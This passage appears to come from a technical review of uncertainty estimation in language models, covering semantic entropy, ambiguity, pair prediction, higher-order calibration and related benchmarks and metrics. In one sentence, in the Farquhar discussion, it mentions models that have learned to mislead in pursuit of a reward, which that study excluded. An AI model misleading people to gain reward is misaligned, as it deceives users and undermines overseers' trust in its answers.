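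| Prediction for the three right drugs and the wrong one | Entropy H(p) | Chance that a sampled answer is wrong | EU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01, 0 | 0.11 | 0% | 1.28 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0 | 1.03 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.40, 0.24, 0.16, 0.20 | 1.32 | 20% | 0.22 |

Predictive entropy is highest for the only prediction that can produce a wrong answer, so it scores well when evaluated by correctness. But it is lowest for the prediction with the most epistemic uncertainty.

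Most correctness tests use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random, and 1 is perfect.

### Semantic entropy as an error detector

Kuhn and colleagues presented semantic entropy in 2023 as a way to decide whether to trust an answer. They tested it on four models from the open OPT family, with between 2.7 and 30 billion parameters, using about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA, with ten sampled answers per question. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, while counting the distinct meanings among the ten answers gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model produced 3.89 distinct meanings on average when it was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

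Kuhn and colleagues marked answers loosely, counting an answer as correct if it scored above 0.3 on a standard measure of word overlap with the reference answer. If the reference answer were "the polar bear", "the Arctic fox" would be marked correct, because one word in three matches. This probably matters little here, because they got similar results with other rules, including exact matching.

Farquhar and colleagues made a narrower claim in *Nature* in 2024. They set out to detect confabulations, their term for wrong and arbitrary answers, which change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For instance, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. They excluded errors that a model makes consistently because it learned a misconception, reasons badly in a systematic way, or has learned to mislead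 in pursuit of a reward.

The experiments covered six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, on trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording. A classifier trained on the models' hidden states reached 0.687, and asking the model whether its own answer was true reached 0.698. Semantic entropy's advantage was stable, and its average AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size.

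The labels in this test marked all wrong answers, whether or not they were arbitrary, so Farquhar and colleagues call their figures a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. That is fair, but confabulations are also by definition easier to detect than wrong answers in general, because they vary and semantic entropy measures variation. Distinguishing them from right answers that also vary, as happens when a question is ambiguous, is harder. An average AUROC doesn't show how often ambiguity caused a false alarm.

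In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had to deal with something like ambiguity. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, from which they extracted 150 factual claims. Sampling each sentence again would not have worked, because a new sentence might describe the person's family instead of their profession. That variation would show that the model was unsure which fact to mention, not whether it knew the facts. So a language model turned each claim into questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Asking these narrower questions removed most of the harmless variation from the answers. The average semantic entropy over the questions detected false claims better than two methods that asked GPT-4 to judge the claims itself.

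(The word "confabulation" has no settled meaning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for nearly the opposite, errors that recur however the question is phrased, and calls errors that disappear after rephrasing "semantic illusions".)

### Repeated errors and false alarms

If every sampled answer has the same meaning, semantic entropy is zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, on TriviaQA and on CSQA, a set of questions in Chinese. They report that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that a model repeated every time were wrong. Calculated from their precision figures, the share is about 44 per cent on CSQA and 25 per cent on TriviaQA for Qwen3-8B, and 23 and 14 per cent for ERNIE. On questions where the model repeated its answer every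 time, the AUROC of semantic entropy is exactly 0.5, because all its scores are tied.

Changing the sampling temperature doesn't remove the problem. Simhi and colleagues found that confident errors became even more common when they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5, the setting at which Kuhn and colleagues had found semantic entropy most accurate.

Ma and colleagues propose a score based on logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into next-word probabilities. The conversion discards the logits' overall level, so logits of 12 and 10 give the same probabilities (0.88 and 0.12) as logits of 2 and 0. The score, semantic energy, averages the negative logits of the sampled words within each group of answers, so higher logits mean lower uncertainty. On questions where all the answers agreed, its AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.67. Over all questions, it was between 0.75 and 0.81, compared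 with 0.70 to 0.77 for semantic entropy.

The non-identifiability proof doesn't cover this score, because logits contain information that p leaves out. But there is little theoretical reason to trust that information. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the usual training loss, so any link between the logits' overall level and the model's knowledge is a by-product of training. Ma and colleagues also tested the score only against correctness, so their results don't show whether it separates ignorance from ambiguity.

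Ma and colleagues say semantic entropy reflects only aleatoric uncertainty, whereas Farquhar and colleagues say the errors it detects come from a lack of knowledge. Each description fits some questions, but we can't tell from the entropy alone which one applies.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027) point out in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* that "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century" mean different things but do not conflict, since the first entails the second. Semantic entropy counts them as separate answers, which can cause a false alarm. Their alternative adds the probability of a general answer to that of the more specific answers that entail it, and computes entropy over the specific ones. It then multiplies the result by 1 plus the share of answer pairs that contradict each other. Across four sets of questions and eight models, this raised the AUROC by up to 7.1 per cent over semantic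 entropy.

Dong and colleagues leave ambiguous questions aside, but the multiplier could help with some of them. Three equally likely hormones that exclude one another would score 2 × 1.10 = 2.20, while three equally likely drugs that are all suitable would score 1.10. This improvement requires an entailment model to classify the drugs as compatible. It would also reduce the false alarm without removing it, because a model with no epistemic uncertainty about the three drugs would still score well above zero.

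### Asking for every right answer

*MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) found that entropy and answer consistency remain useful when questions have several right answers. This seems to contradict the near-random scores on MAQA\*. The two studies share a source of questions, but they gave the models different tasks and scored different things.

The original MAQA has 2,042 questions: 642 on world knowledge, 400 on mathematics and 1,000 on common sense. Each asks for all the right answers. For example, one asks who judged the first season of *Britain's Got Talent* (Simon Cowell, Piers Morgan and Amanda Holden). Yang and colleagues measured entropy over the next word at the start of each listed answer. To measure consistency, they sampled five responses and calculated how much each pair of lists overlapped. They scored both measures by AUROC against correctness, which they judged mainly by precision,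 the share of listed answers that are right.

| Score and type of question | One right answer | Several right answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Entropy, world knowledge | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Entropy, mathematics | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Entropy, common sense | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Consistency, world knowledge | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Consistency, mathematics | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Consistency, common sense | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The entropy figures are averages over six models and the consistency figures over five, and the two sets of models only partly overlap, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The single-answer questions also come from other datasets, so their content may explain part of each difference.

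Consistency probably holds up because the three right names form only one right set, so variation between a model's lists is evidence of error. This would also explain why semantic entropy did better when Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann asked models for a whole distribution.

Entropy at the start of each answer is more affected by the number of right answers. A model that knew the three judges and had no preferred order would have an entropy of 1.10 before the first name, 0.69 before the second and zero before the third. In practice, models do have preferences. Yang and colleagues found that the probability of the top word fell as the number of right answers grew, but the total probability of the top five words stayed about the same. They conclude that a model ranks the answers internally. Entropy did better when they asked the model to give the most probable and common answers first.

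The quantity that entropy is tested against matters as much as the task. Always answering "Simon Cowell" would count as a success by the correctness measure but as a large error on MAQA\*, like always answering "heat" for the fire triangle. Entropy can therefore help to find wrong items in a list and still be almost useless for ranking questions by KL(p\*‖p). Yang and colleagues write that entropy and consistency effectively estimate "model uncertainty", but their results support a more modest claim, that these scores predict errors.

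They also ran Llama-3-8B on AmbigQA, where the AUROC of entropy fell only from 0.79 on questions with one answer to 0.76 on questions with several. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model given an ambiguous question usually answers only one interpretation of it. This keeps its entropy low, though the user may have meant something else.

### Adding a prediction of ambiguity

If ambiguity weakens the link between entropy and error, information about which questions are ambiguous should improve an error detector. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested this in 2026 with six uncertainty scores, five models and three datasets (AmbigQA, TriviaQA and NCQA). NCQA is a small set of yes-or-no questions on which sources conflict.

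They report the prediction rejection ratio, or PRR. To calculate it, we reject a model's answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and track the accuracy of those that remain. The PRR is the improvement in average accuracy over random rejection, divided by the improvement that a perfect ranking would give. Suppose a score orders four answers from most to least uncertain, and in that order they are wrong, right, wrong and right. The accuracy is 50 per cent with all four answers, then 67, 50 and 100 as we reject the first three, which averages 66.7. A perfect ranking would average 79.2 and a random one 50, so the PRR is 16.7/29.2, or 0.57. A negative value means the ranking is worse than random.

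Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a small network to turn an uncertainty score into a probability of error, and tried two ways of accounting for ambiguity. One design trains separate networks for ambiguous and unambiguous questions and weights their outputs by the probability that the question is ambiguous. The other adjusts the error score in proportion to that probability. The table gives the PRR for Qwen3-14B, using the better design in each case.

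| Input and dataset | Without ambiguity | With predicted ambiguity | With ambiguity labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| All six scores, AmbigQA | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| All six scores, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The gains for semantic entropy are large, but ambiguity probably accounts for only part of them. Predicted ambiguity helped more than the actual labels did, even though the predictor's AUROC was only 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. Another explanation is that the predictor draws on other uncertainty scores, so its output may contain information about errors that semantic entropy lacks. The small gains when all six scores are available support this explanation. The labels give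 a cleaner estimate of what ambiguity adds to semantic entropy, about 0.05 on AmbigQA and 0.03 on TriviaQA.

It is unclear how many TriviaQA questions are labelled ambiguous. The 16 per cent estimate given earlier conflicts with the accuracy figures that Staliūnaitė and colleagues report. Qwen3-14B answered 71.9 per cent of all questions correctly, 75.9 per cent of the unambiguous ones and 67.5 per cent of the ambiguous ones. These figures are consistent only if about 48 per cent of the questions are labelled ambiguous, and the figures for the other models imply nearly the same share.

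They also chose their settings on the same validation questions they used to report results, and they acknowledge that this may make the scores look better than they would on new questions. The method needs training questions labeled for ambiguity, which many subjects don't have.

On NCQA, the labels raised the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.09 to 0.97, but the scoring nearly guarantees this gain. If both "yes" and "no" count as right for an ambiguous question, the label identifies answers that cannot be wrong. The test set has only 100 questions, and one of the designs with predicted ambiguity scored −0.55.

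The six scores performed differently when used alone. On AmbigQA, the probability of the most likely answer had a PRR of 0.48, better than semantic entropy, and SAR reached 0.53. Iterative prompting, which was designed to respond only to epistemic uncertainty, scored 0.01.

### Reading a probability as confidence or as human variation

Correctness labels assume that someone can determine which answers are right. People often disagree on tasks such as judging whether a comment is hateful, and that disagreement may be what a model should predict. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) shows that researchers interpret the same probabilities in two ways without always saying which they mean.

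Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.7 probability of being positive. The 0.7 could describe the model's confidence, meaning that the model is right about 70 per cent of the time when its top probability is 0.7. It could also describe human variation, meaning that 70 per cent of people would call this particular review positive. The first meaning applies to a collection of predictions rather than to one review, so a model can satisfy it without learning anything about individual reviews. If 70 per cent of all reviews are positive, a model that gives every review 0.7 satisfies it perfectly.

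Baan and colleagues recommend using the predictive distribution to represent human variation and a separate component to estimate the chance of error. This is sensible because ordinary training rewards a model for matching the labels, not for representing uncertainty about its own probabilities.

If p\* is the distribution of labels in a population, a large enough sample of annotators estimates it directly. This suits tasks where people's judgements define the right answer, such as sentiment or offensiveness. Baan and colleagues list several difficulties even for these tasks. Most datasets have one label per input, and nobody knows how many are enough. If 90 per cent of people would give one label and 10 per cent another, the true entropy is 0.33, but ten annotators will all agree about 35 per cent of the time, and the estimate will be zero. Careless annotators raise the estimate by adding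 disagreement that doesn't reflect a real difference of opinion.

Pooling different groups can also mislead. If half of a population always chooses one label and half always chooses the other, the pooled distribution is 50/50, although no individual is in doubt. The instructions also matter, because some projects ask annotators for their own opinions and others give them rules meant to produce a single answer. A dataset labeled under such rules has no aleatoric uncertainty by design, even if it contains the same comments as a dataset of opinions.

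For factual questions, annotators' answers are a poor substitute for p\*. Suppose 40 per cent of a panel thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the rest say Canberra. A model that gives Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 would have a measured epistemic uncertainty of 1.18, almost all of it caused by the panel's ignorance. Disagreement about a fact can be evidence of ambiguity only after someone has checked that the competing answers are right.

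### Benchmarks for separating the two uncertainties

The largest tests against human disagreement use images. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compares nineteen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods, including ensembles, produce a spread of predictions whose uncertainty can be divided into mutual information and the mean entropy of the individual predictions. The two parts ranked the images similarly, which suggests that they do not measure different things. Their rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

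Mucsányi and colleagues took the entropy of several annotators' labels for each image as its true aleatoric uncertainty. Almost every method's score had a rank correlation with this entropy of between 0.37 and 0.46. They had no such reference for epistemic uncertainty, so they tested whether scores were higher for artificially corrupted images than for clean ones. This test is an imperfect substitute because corruption such as blurring can also make an image harder for people to label.

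The exception was a method that measures how far an image's features, as computed by the network, are from those of the training data. It was the best at finding corrupted images, but its scores were unrelated to annotators' disagreement. Those scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with an ordinary network's, so the two together came much closer to separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty than any decomposition did. The method's success came partly from tuning on the same level of corruption, and its lead disappeared at the next level.

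De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that correlated estimates do not prove failure. If a model has also learned least about the ambiguous images, accurate estimates of the two uncertainties have to rise together. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated this. They found that ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images for models to learn from, and estimated the unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. Noise in the annotators' labels would tend to lower that estimate, so the true figure may be higher, but it would have to be much higher to explain correlations of 0.78 and above.

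De Jong and colleagues identify a more serious problem in the usual way of testing. A score that measures only total uncertainty rises with both ignorance and ambiguity, so it can pass a test for each without separating them. We would therefore expect a measure of total uncertainty to find errors and correlate with human disagreement, as predictive entropy does. To show separation, a test must also check that each estimate stays constant when only the other kind of uncertainty changes.

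They trained image classifiers on 1 to 100 per cent of the data, which should change only epistemic uncertainty, and then with 0 to 100 per cent of the labels shuffled, which should change mainly aleatoric uncertainty. In both cases they measured the added uncertainty by the resulting fall in accuracy. The table gives the size of the correlations for an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet.

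| Estimate | Correlation when the amount of data changes | Correlation when label noise changes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mutual information | 0.97 (ideal: 1) | 0.02 (ideal: 0) |
| Mean entropy of the members | 0.95 (ideal: 0) | 1.00 (ideal: 1) |

Mutual information passed both tests, while the members' entropy responded to the amount of data almost as strongly as to label noise. This is the best result for mutual information in any of these experiments, but a correlation near zero could also come from an estimate that rises and then falls as noise increases.

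The result did not hold for pretrained networks. De Jong and colleagues further trained three copies of an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10. Mutual information then had a correlation of 0.99 with label noise, compared with 0.31 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. All three copies started from the same weights, which left little room for their predictions to differ. Developers usually adapt language models from a single pretrained model too, so the pretrained result is probably more relevant to language models.

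These experiments changed the uncertainty of whole datasets and compared averages. De Jong and colleagues note that an estimate could pass such a dataset-level test and still assign the wrong kind of uncertainty to individual images.

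## Methods that use more than a single prediction

A single predictive distribution does not determine a question's aleatoric uncertainty, so any method that separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty needs another source of information. Researchers have collected several answers to each question, compared a model with a stronger one, put hints in the prompt, generated clarifications, and trained models on labels for how ambiguous each question is. Each approach depends on an assumption, and some assumptions are much easier to meet than others.

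### Two tosses of the same coin

Box A contains only fair coins. In Box B, half the coins have two heads and the other half have two tails. If we toss each coin only once, both boxes give heads half the time, so we can't tell which box we have, however many coins we toss. If we toss each coin twice, the two tosses match half the time for Box A and every time for Box B.

A calibrated model that can't tell the coins apart predicts 50/50 for every coin in either box. Its epistemic uncertainty is zero for Box A and 0.69 for Box B, and the second toss is enough to show the difference.

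Suppose a coin lands heads with probability q. Two independent tosses of it both land heads with probability q². Over a whole box, the chance of heads is therefore the mean of q, and the chance of two heads is the mean of q². This gives the variance of q:

Var(q) = mean q² − (mean q)² = P(two heads) − P(heads)².

The result is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for Box A and 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 for Box B. We can find every term on the right-hand side by counting, even though we never learn q for any single coin.

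The same argument works for questions with more than two possible answers. If a calibrated model makes the prediction p for a set of questions, then over that set

mean squared error = P(two independent answers agree) − Σ p²,

where the squared error is the sum of the squared differences between p\* and p. For a prediction of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Σ p² is 0.38. If the prediction is exactly right for every question, two independent answers agree 38 per cent of the time and the error is zero. If every question has one right answer, they always agree and the error is 0.62.

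Pairs of answers determine the average squared error exactly, but they only confine the average KL divergence to a narrow range. Suppose a box of coins gives heads half the time, and two tosses of the same coin match 75 per cent of the time. If half the coins are fair and the rest are split evenly between two-headed and two-tailed, the average KL divergence is 0.35. If half the coins land heads about 85 per cent of the time and the other half about 15 per cent, it is 0.28. Every box that fits both frequencies falls within this range, whereas single tosses allow anything from 0 to 0.69. A third toss of each coin wouldn't distinguish these two boxes, but a fourth would, because all four tosses match for 56 per cent of the coins in the first box and 53 per cent in the second.

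An earlier method, *Second Order Calibration* (2015), estimated the spread of the true values from single observations. It required a known formula for how the observations vary around each true value. A single yes-or-no answer doesn't give enough information to estimate that spread, as the two boxes show.

### Training a model on pairs of answers

A new question comes without answers, so a method has to predict a pair of them. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model on questions that each have two independent answers. The model predicts the first answer from the question alone, then predicts the second from the question and the first answer. They compare the model to a student who peeks at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know.

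Let p(y) be the probability the model gives to answer y, and p(y|y) the probability it gives to y after seeing that someone else answered y. Suppose a model gives insulin a probability of one third on the hormone question, but has learned that independent answers to questions of this kind always agree. After it sees "insulin", the probability rises to 1. On the drug question, it gives metformin 0.5 both before and after seeing "metformin", because one person's choice of drug doesn't help predict the next person's.

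If the model's predictions for pairs are calibrated, the variance formula for coins becomes

V(y) = p(y) × [p(y|y) − p(y)].

Johnson and colleagues prove that V(y) equals the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities of y, averaged over the questions that the model can't distinguish. V(y) is 0.22 for insulin and zero for metformin. To calculate it, we compute the trained model's probability for its own answer twice, the second time as though an expert had just given that answer. This step doesn't require a second answer.

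They also derive a limit on hallucinations, which they define as answers with a true probability of zero. Let q be the true probability of y, which can vary over the questions that the model can't tell apart. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(mean q)² ≤ mean q² × (share of questions where q is above zero).

For a calibrated model, mean q is p(y) and mean q² is p(y) × p(y|y). The share of questions for which y is a possible answer is therefore at least

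C(y) = p(y) / p(y|y).

This ratio is 1 for metformin and one third for insulin. A system that answers only when C is at least 0.95 will hallucinate in at most 5 per cent of its answers, no matter how many correct answers each question has. Semantic entropy can't provide this guarantee, because it is high for both questions.

The guarantee for the probabilities is looser. Johnson and colleagues prove that the error exceeds √(V/0.05) for at most 5 per cent of questions. If the probability of metformin rises only from 0.5 to 0.6 after the hint, V is 0.05 and the limit on the error is 1, which is already the largest error possible. For a limit of 0.14, the probability could rise only to about 0.502.

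All of this requires calibrated predictions for pairs, which is a strong assumption. Johnson and colleagues avoid it for questions with two possible answers by writing each answer as 1 or 0 and multiplying the two errors, (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p), where p is the predicted probability of a 1 and q is the true probability. Because the answers are independent, the average of this product is exactly (q − p)², whether or not the model is calibrated. If the model predicts 0.5, the product is always 0.25 for a two-headed coin and averages zero for a fair one. A single product is far too noisy to judge one question, but averaging the products over a separate set of questions gives a correction to the reported variance.

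### How well pair prediction worked

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images, each labeled by at least 50 people. They trained networks on pairs of labels and compared the predicted squared error with the actual one. In a harder version, they added extra classes and scrambled the middle of each image.

| Method | Predicted error | Actual error | Predicted error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
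|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, distance-aware network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error almost tripled in the harder version, but its members disagreed no more. The predictions from pairs rose with the error. This is good evidence that the second label provides information that disagreement between models does not, at least on images with about ten categories.

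In the test closest to question answering, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model with 19 million parameters to make true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number", with early digits appearing more often than late ones. The statements vary in wording and content, so a statement can have a low probability either because the model doesn't know the digit or because there are many true things to say about it. In most groups of statements with similar values of C, the share of false ones was slightly below 1 − C, as the theory predicts. Filtering by C kept out falsehoods about as well as, or better than, filtering by probability or by the size of groups of statements with the same meaning.

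The examples for digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, allow a rough check. If a model has learned nothing about a digit, C should be close to the fraction of the ten possible digits that make the statement true.

| Statement about the digit | C | Share of digits for which it is true |
|---|---:|---:|
| It is even | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Its name has five letters | 0.28 | 0.3 |
| It is spelled S E V E N | 0.09 | 0.1 |
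| It is the number six | 0.29 | 0.1 |

Three of the four values are close. The last is too high, either because the model leaned towards six or because it was miscalibrated. Some other values of C were certainly wrong because they exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. On rare malformed statements, C reached about 10,000. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting answers when C is far from 1 in either direction. It is hard to calibrate a model over every possible pair of sentences, and these failures occurred on a task much narrower than open conversation.

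The method also works for actions. In a simulated game, experts cross a frozen lake and avoid a dangerous patch, which the model can see in only half the episodes. Ordinary imitation would lead the model to cross at random when it can't see the patch. With a limit on C, the model took only paths that were safe wherever the patch was.

### Predicting how the true distributions vary

Pairs of answers give the variance of the true probabilities, and longer lists give more of their distribution. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) has a model predict a mixture, which is a list of possible true distributions with a weight for each. For Box A, the right mixture puts all its weight on 50/50. For Box B, it puts half on a 100% chance of heads and half on a 100% chance of tails.

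A model is higher-order calibrated if, over all questions with the same predicted mixture, the true distributions occur in the predicted proportions. Hoarau's test for ensembles is weaker, because it only requires the mixture's average to be right for those questions. If a model is higher-order calibrated, the mean entropy of the distributions in the mixture equals the average aleatoric uncertainty over those questions. The mixture's mutual information equals the average of KL(p\*‖p), where p\* is a question's true distribution and p is the mixture's average. Both equalities hold whatever the true distributions look like, and they apply to ensembles that are higher-order calibrated.

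The earlier ensemble, whose three members were each certain of a different diabetes drug, would be higher-order calibrated only if each drug were the sole right answer to a third of the questions that receive those predictions. If all three drugs are right for every question, the ensemble is not higher-order calibrated, even though its average prediction is perfect.

Nobody can observe the true distributions directly, so Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues estimate them from k independent answers to each question. They group questions by an ordinary model's prediction and use the answer frequencies of the questions in each group as that group's mixture. The gap between this practical version and full higher-order calibration is at most the number of possible answers divided by 2√k, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 2. With ten possible answers and 50 answers collected per question,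 the bound is 0.71, which is a weak guarantee.

Two answers are enough to estimate aleatoric uncertainty if we measure it by 4q(1 − q) instead of Shannon entropy. This measure, the Brier entropy, is twice the chance that two independent answers to a yes-or-no question differ. Estimating Shannon entropy, which is used in H(p\*), takes more answers because it depends on more than the variance. Calculating it directly from the frequencies in two tosses would give a biased estimate. Two tosses of a fair coin match half the time, and a matching pair has zero entropy, so the average estimate over Box A would be 0.35, when the true value is 0.69.

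In their own test on CIFAR-10H, the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as k grew, and using more than two labels clearly helped. The images with the highest ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty were mostly easy for people but unusual, such as photos of objects from odd angles. The most aleatoric images were mostly blurry or otherwise ambiguous, and annotators had disagreed about them.

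The amount of data needed is a serious obstacle for language. The theorem guarantees an estimate of one group's mixture to within 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence, from about 1,000 questions with two labels each if there are two possible answers, and about 8,200 if there are ten. With ten possible answers and ten labels per question, the guarantee requires almost 13 million questions. Fewer would probably be enough in practice, but open-ended questions can have far more than ten possible answers.

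The answers also have to be independent draws from the right distribution. If the second answer copies the first 20 per cent of the time, two answers to a 50/50 question agree 60 per cent of the time, and the estimated variance is 0.05 instead of zero, so the estimate counts some of the question's ambiguity as epistemic uncertainty. Answers taken from the internet may not be independent, because many pages repeat one another. Independent people can also share a misconception, and a model trained on their answers would treat the misconception as a possible right answer.

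Some outcomes happen only once, so they can't give a pair. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a patient's eventual health, which they contrast with two doctors reading the same X-ray. Pairs could also come from a large model that a smaller one learns to imitate. We can draw as many independent answers from the large model as we like, but p\* is then the large model's distribution, including its errors.

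### A stronger model in place of the truth

After "Vänern is the largest lake in", there is really only one continuation, so a model that spreads its probability lacks knowledge. After "Vänern is", there are many, so a model can spread its probability without lacking knowledge. To separate these cases in ordinary text, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, took places where a small model was uncertain about the next token (a word or part of a word) and checked a larger model from the same family. They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the larger model was almost certain, and aleatoric if the larger model was also uncertain.

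They then trained probes to predict these labels from the small model's hidden states, without access to the larger model. To prevent the probes from relying on the small model's entropy alone, they used only tokens where that entropy was in a narrow range, mostly between 1.39 and 2.08 nats. They also balanced the two labels and matched the preceding tokens, so that a probe couldn't predict the label from a preceding full stop, for example. The text came from outside the models' training data. They trained all the probes in the table on Wikipedia.

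| Test text | AUROC, LLaMA 7B labelled by 65B | AUROC, Pythia 1.4B labelled by 12B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Computer code | 0.79 | 0.67 |

A threshold on the small model's entropy reached only 0.54 for LLaMA and 0.59 for Pythia on Wikipedia. The hidden states therefore contain information about ambiguity that the predictive distribution lacks. The probes also work well enough on other kinds of text that they can't have learned only patterns specific to Wikipedia. These results weaken the conclusion that Tomov and colleagues drew from their own probes, which were trained on far fewer labelled questions. But the two experiments measured different things, so the higher scores don't show that the same probes would succeed on MAQA\*.

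Because the task keeps entropy almost constant, a probe that finds the less ambiguous contexts also helps find epistemic uncertainty. Among a calibrated model's predictions with the same entropy, those in less ambiguous contexts have more epistemic uncertainty on average.

The scores in the table come from an easier version of the task, which left out tokens for which the larger model's entropy was intermediate. Including them lowered the LLaMA probe's accuracy from about 85 to about 75 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The two kinds of token are also very unevenly mixed in real text, which would make the probe's warnings less reliable than in a balanced test.

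A deeper problem is that the larger model may not know the answer either. If neither model knows an obscure person's date of birth, both will be uncertain and the label will be "aleatoric", although only one date is right. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues acknowledge this. Their labels separate what a larger model knows from everything else, which helps in deciding when to use the larger model. But the developer of the most capable model has no stronger one to consult. The labels also apply to single tokens, so they count a choice between two wordings of the same fact as aleatoric. Grouping answers by meaning would avoid this.

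### A hint in the prompt

We can also look for signs of epistemic uncertainty by giving a model a possible answer and asking the question again. This resembles pair prediction, but nobody has trained the model on pairs of independent answers, so the method relies on the model already responding correctly to the suggested answer.

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues tested this on the same kind of labelled tokens. They used each of the model's most likely continuations as a hint, placing it after a copy of the prompt and then repeating the prompt in what looked like a new document. If any hint made the next prediction much more certain, they treated the original uncertainty as epistemic. For LLaMA 7B, the resulting score had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 in the main tests, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the entropy of the original prediction.

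The result depends heavily on the models used and the prompt format. With LLaMA 30B as the small model, the AUROC was 0.61. For three Pythia models it was 0.53 or 0.54, no better than the original entropy. Removing the marker between the two copies of the prompt reduced the LLaMA 7B score from 0.68 to 0.56. Because this one formatting choice matters so much, the method is probably measuring the model's tendency to copy as well as its knowledge.

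Iterative prompting, one of the estimators in the MAQA\* experiments, turns a similar idea into a bound. Let Q(y₁, y₂) be the probability that a model answers y₁, and then answers y₂ when its prompt contains y₁. Assume that true answers are independent, so that the right probability for the pair is R(y₁, y₂) = p\*(y₁) p\*(y₂). The divergence then splits exactly:

KL(Q‖R) = MI(Q) + KL(Q₁‖p\*) + KL(Q₂‖p\*) ≥ MI(Q).

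Here Q₁ and Q₂ are the model's overall distributions for the first and second answers, and MI(Q) is the mutual information between the two answers. MI(Q) is a lower bound on the model's error over the pair, and we can estimate it from the model alone. The divergence takes its arguments in the opposite order from KL(p\*‖p).

Suppose a model gives each of three hormones a probability of one third. When one of them is already in the prompt, it gives that hormone 80 per cent and the other two 10 per cent each. The mutual information is 1.10 − 0.64 = 0.46, so the model must be wrong about the pair of answers. This doesn't contradict the non-identifiability proposition, because the bound uses both the original prediction and how it changes when an answer is added to the prompt.

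However, the bound applies to pairs of answers, and the error may lie entirely in how the model reacts to the hint. A model might answer the drug question with exactly the right probabilities, then repeat "metformin" because it has just appeared in the prompt. Its mutual information would be high although its first answer had no epistemic uncertainty. A model that names a different drug the second time, as a more helpful response, would also have high mutual information. In an ordinary conversation, a second answer depends on the first, so the independence assumption doesn't describe the behaviour that developers usually want.

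Low mutual information does not show that epistemic uncertainty is low, because it is only a lower bound on that uncertainty. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a mutual information of zero. In the experiments described earlier, iterative prompting was only slightly better than semantic entropy on MAQA\* for Gemma 3 12B, and it was almost useless for predicting Qwen3-14B's errors on AmbigQA.

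### Clarifying the question

If a question is ambiguous because of its wording, we can reword it. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) generates several clarifications of a question, adds each one to the original, and collects the model's answers. Let p_c be the prediction after clarification c, and p̄ the average over clarifications. The decomposition is

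H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − mean H(p_c)] + mean H(p_c).

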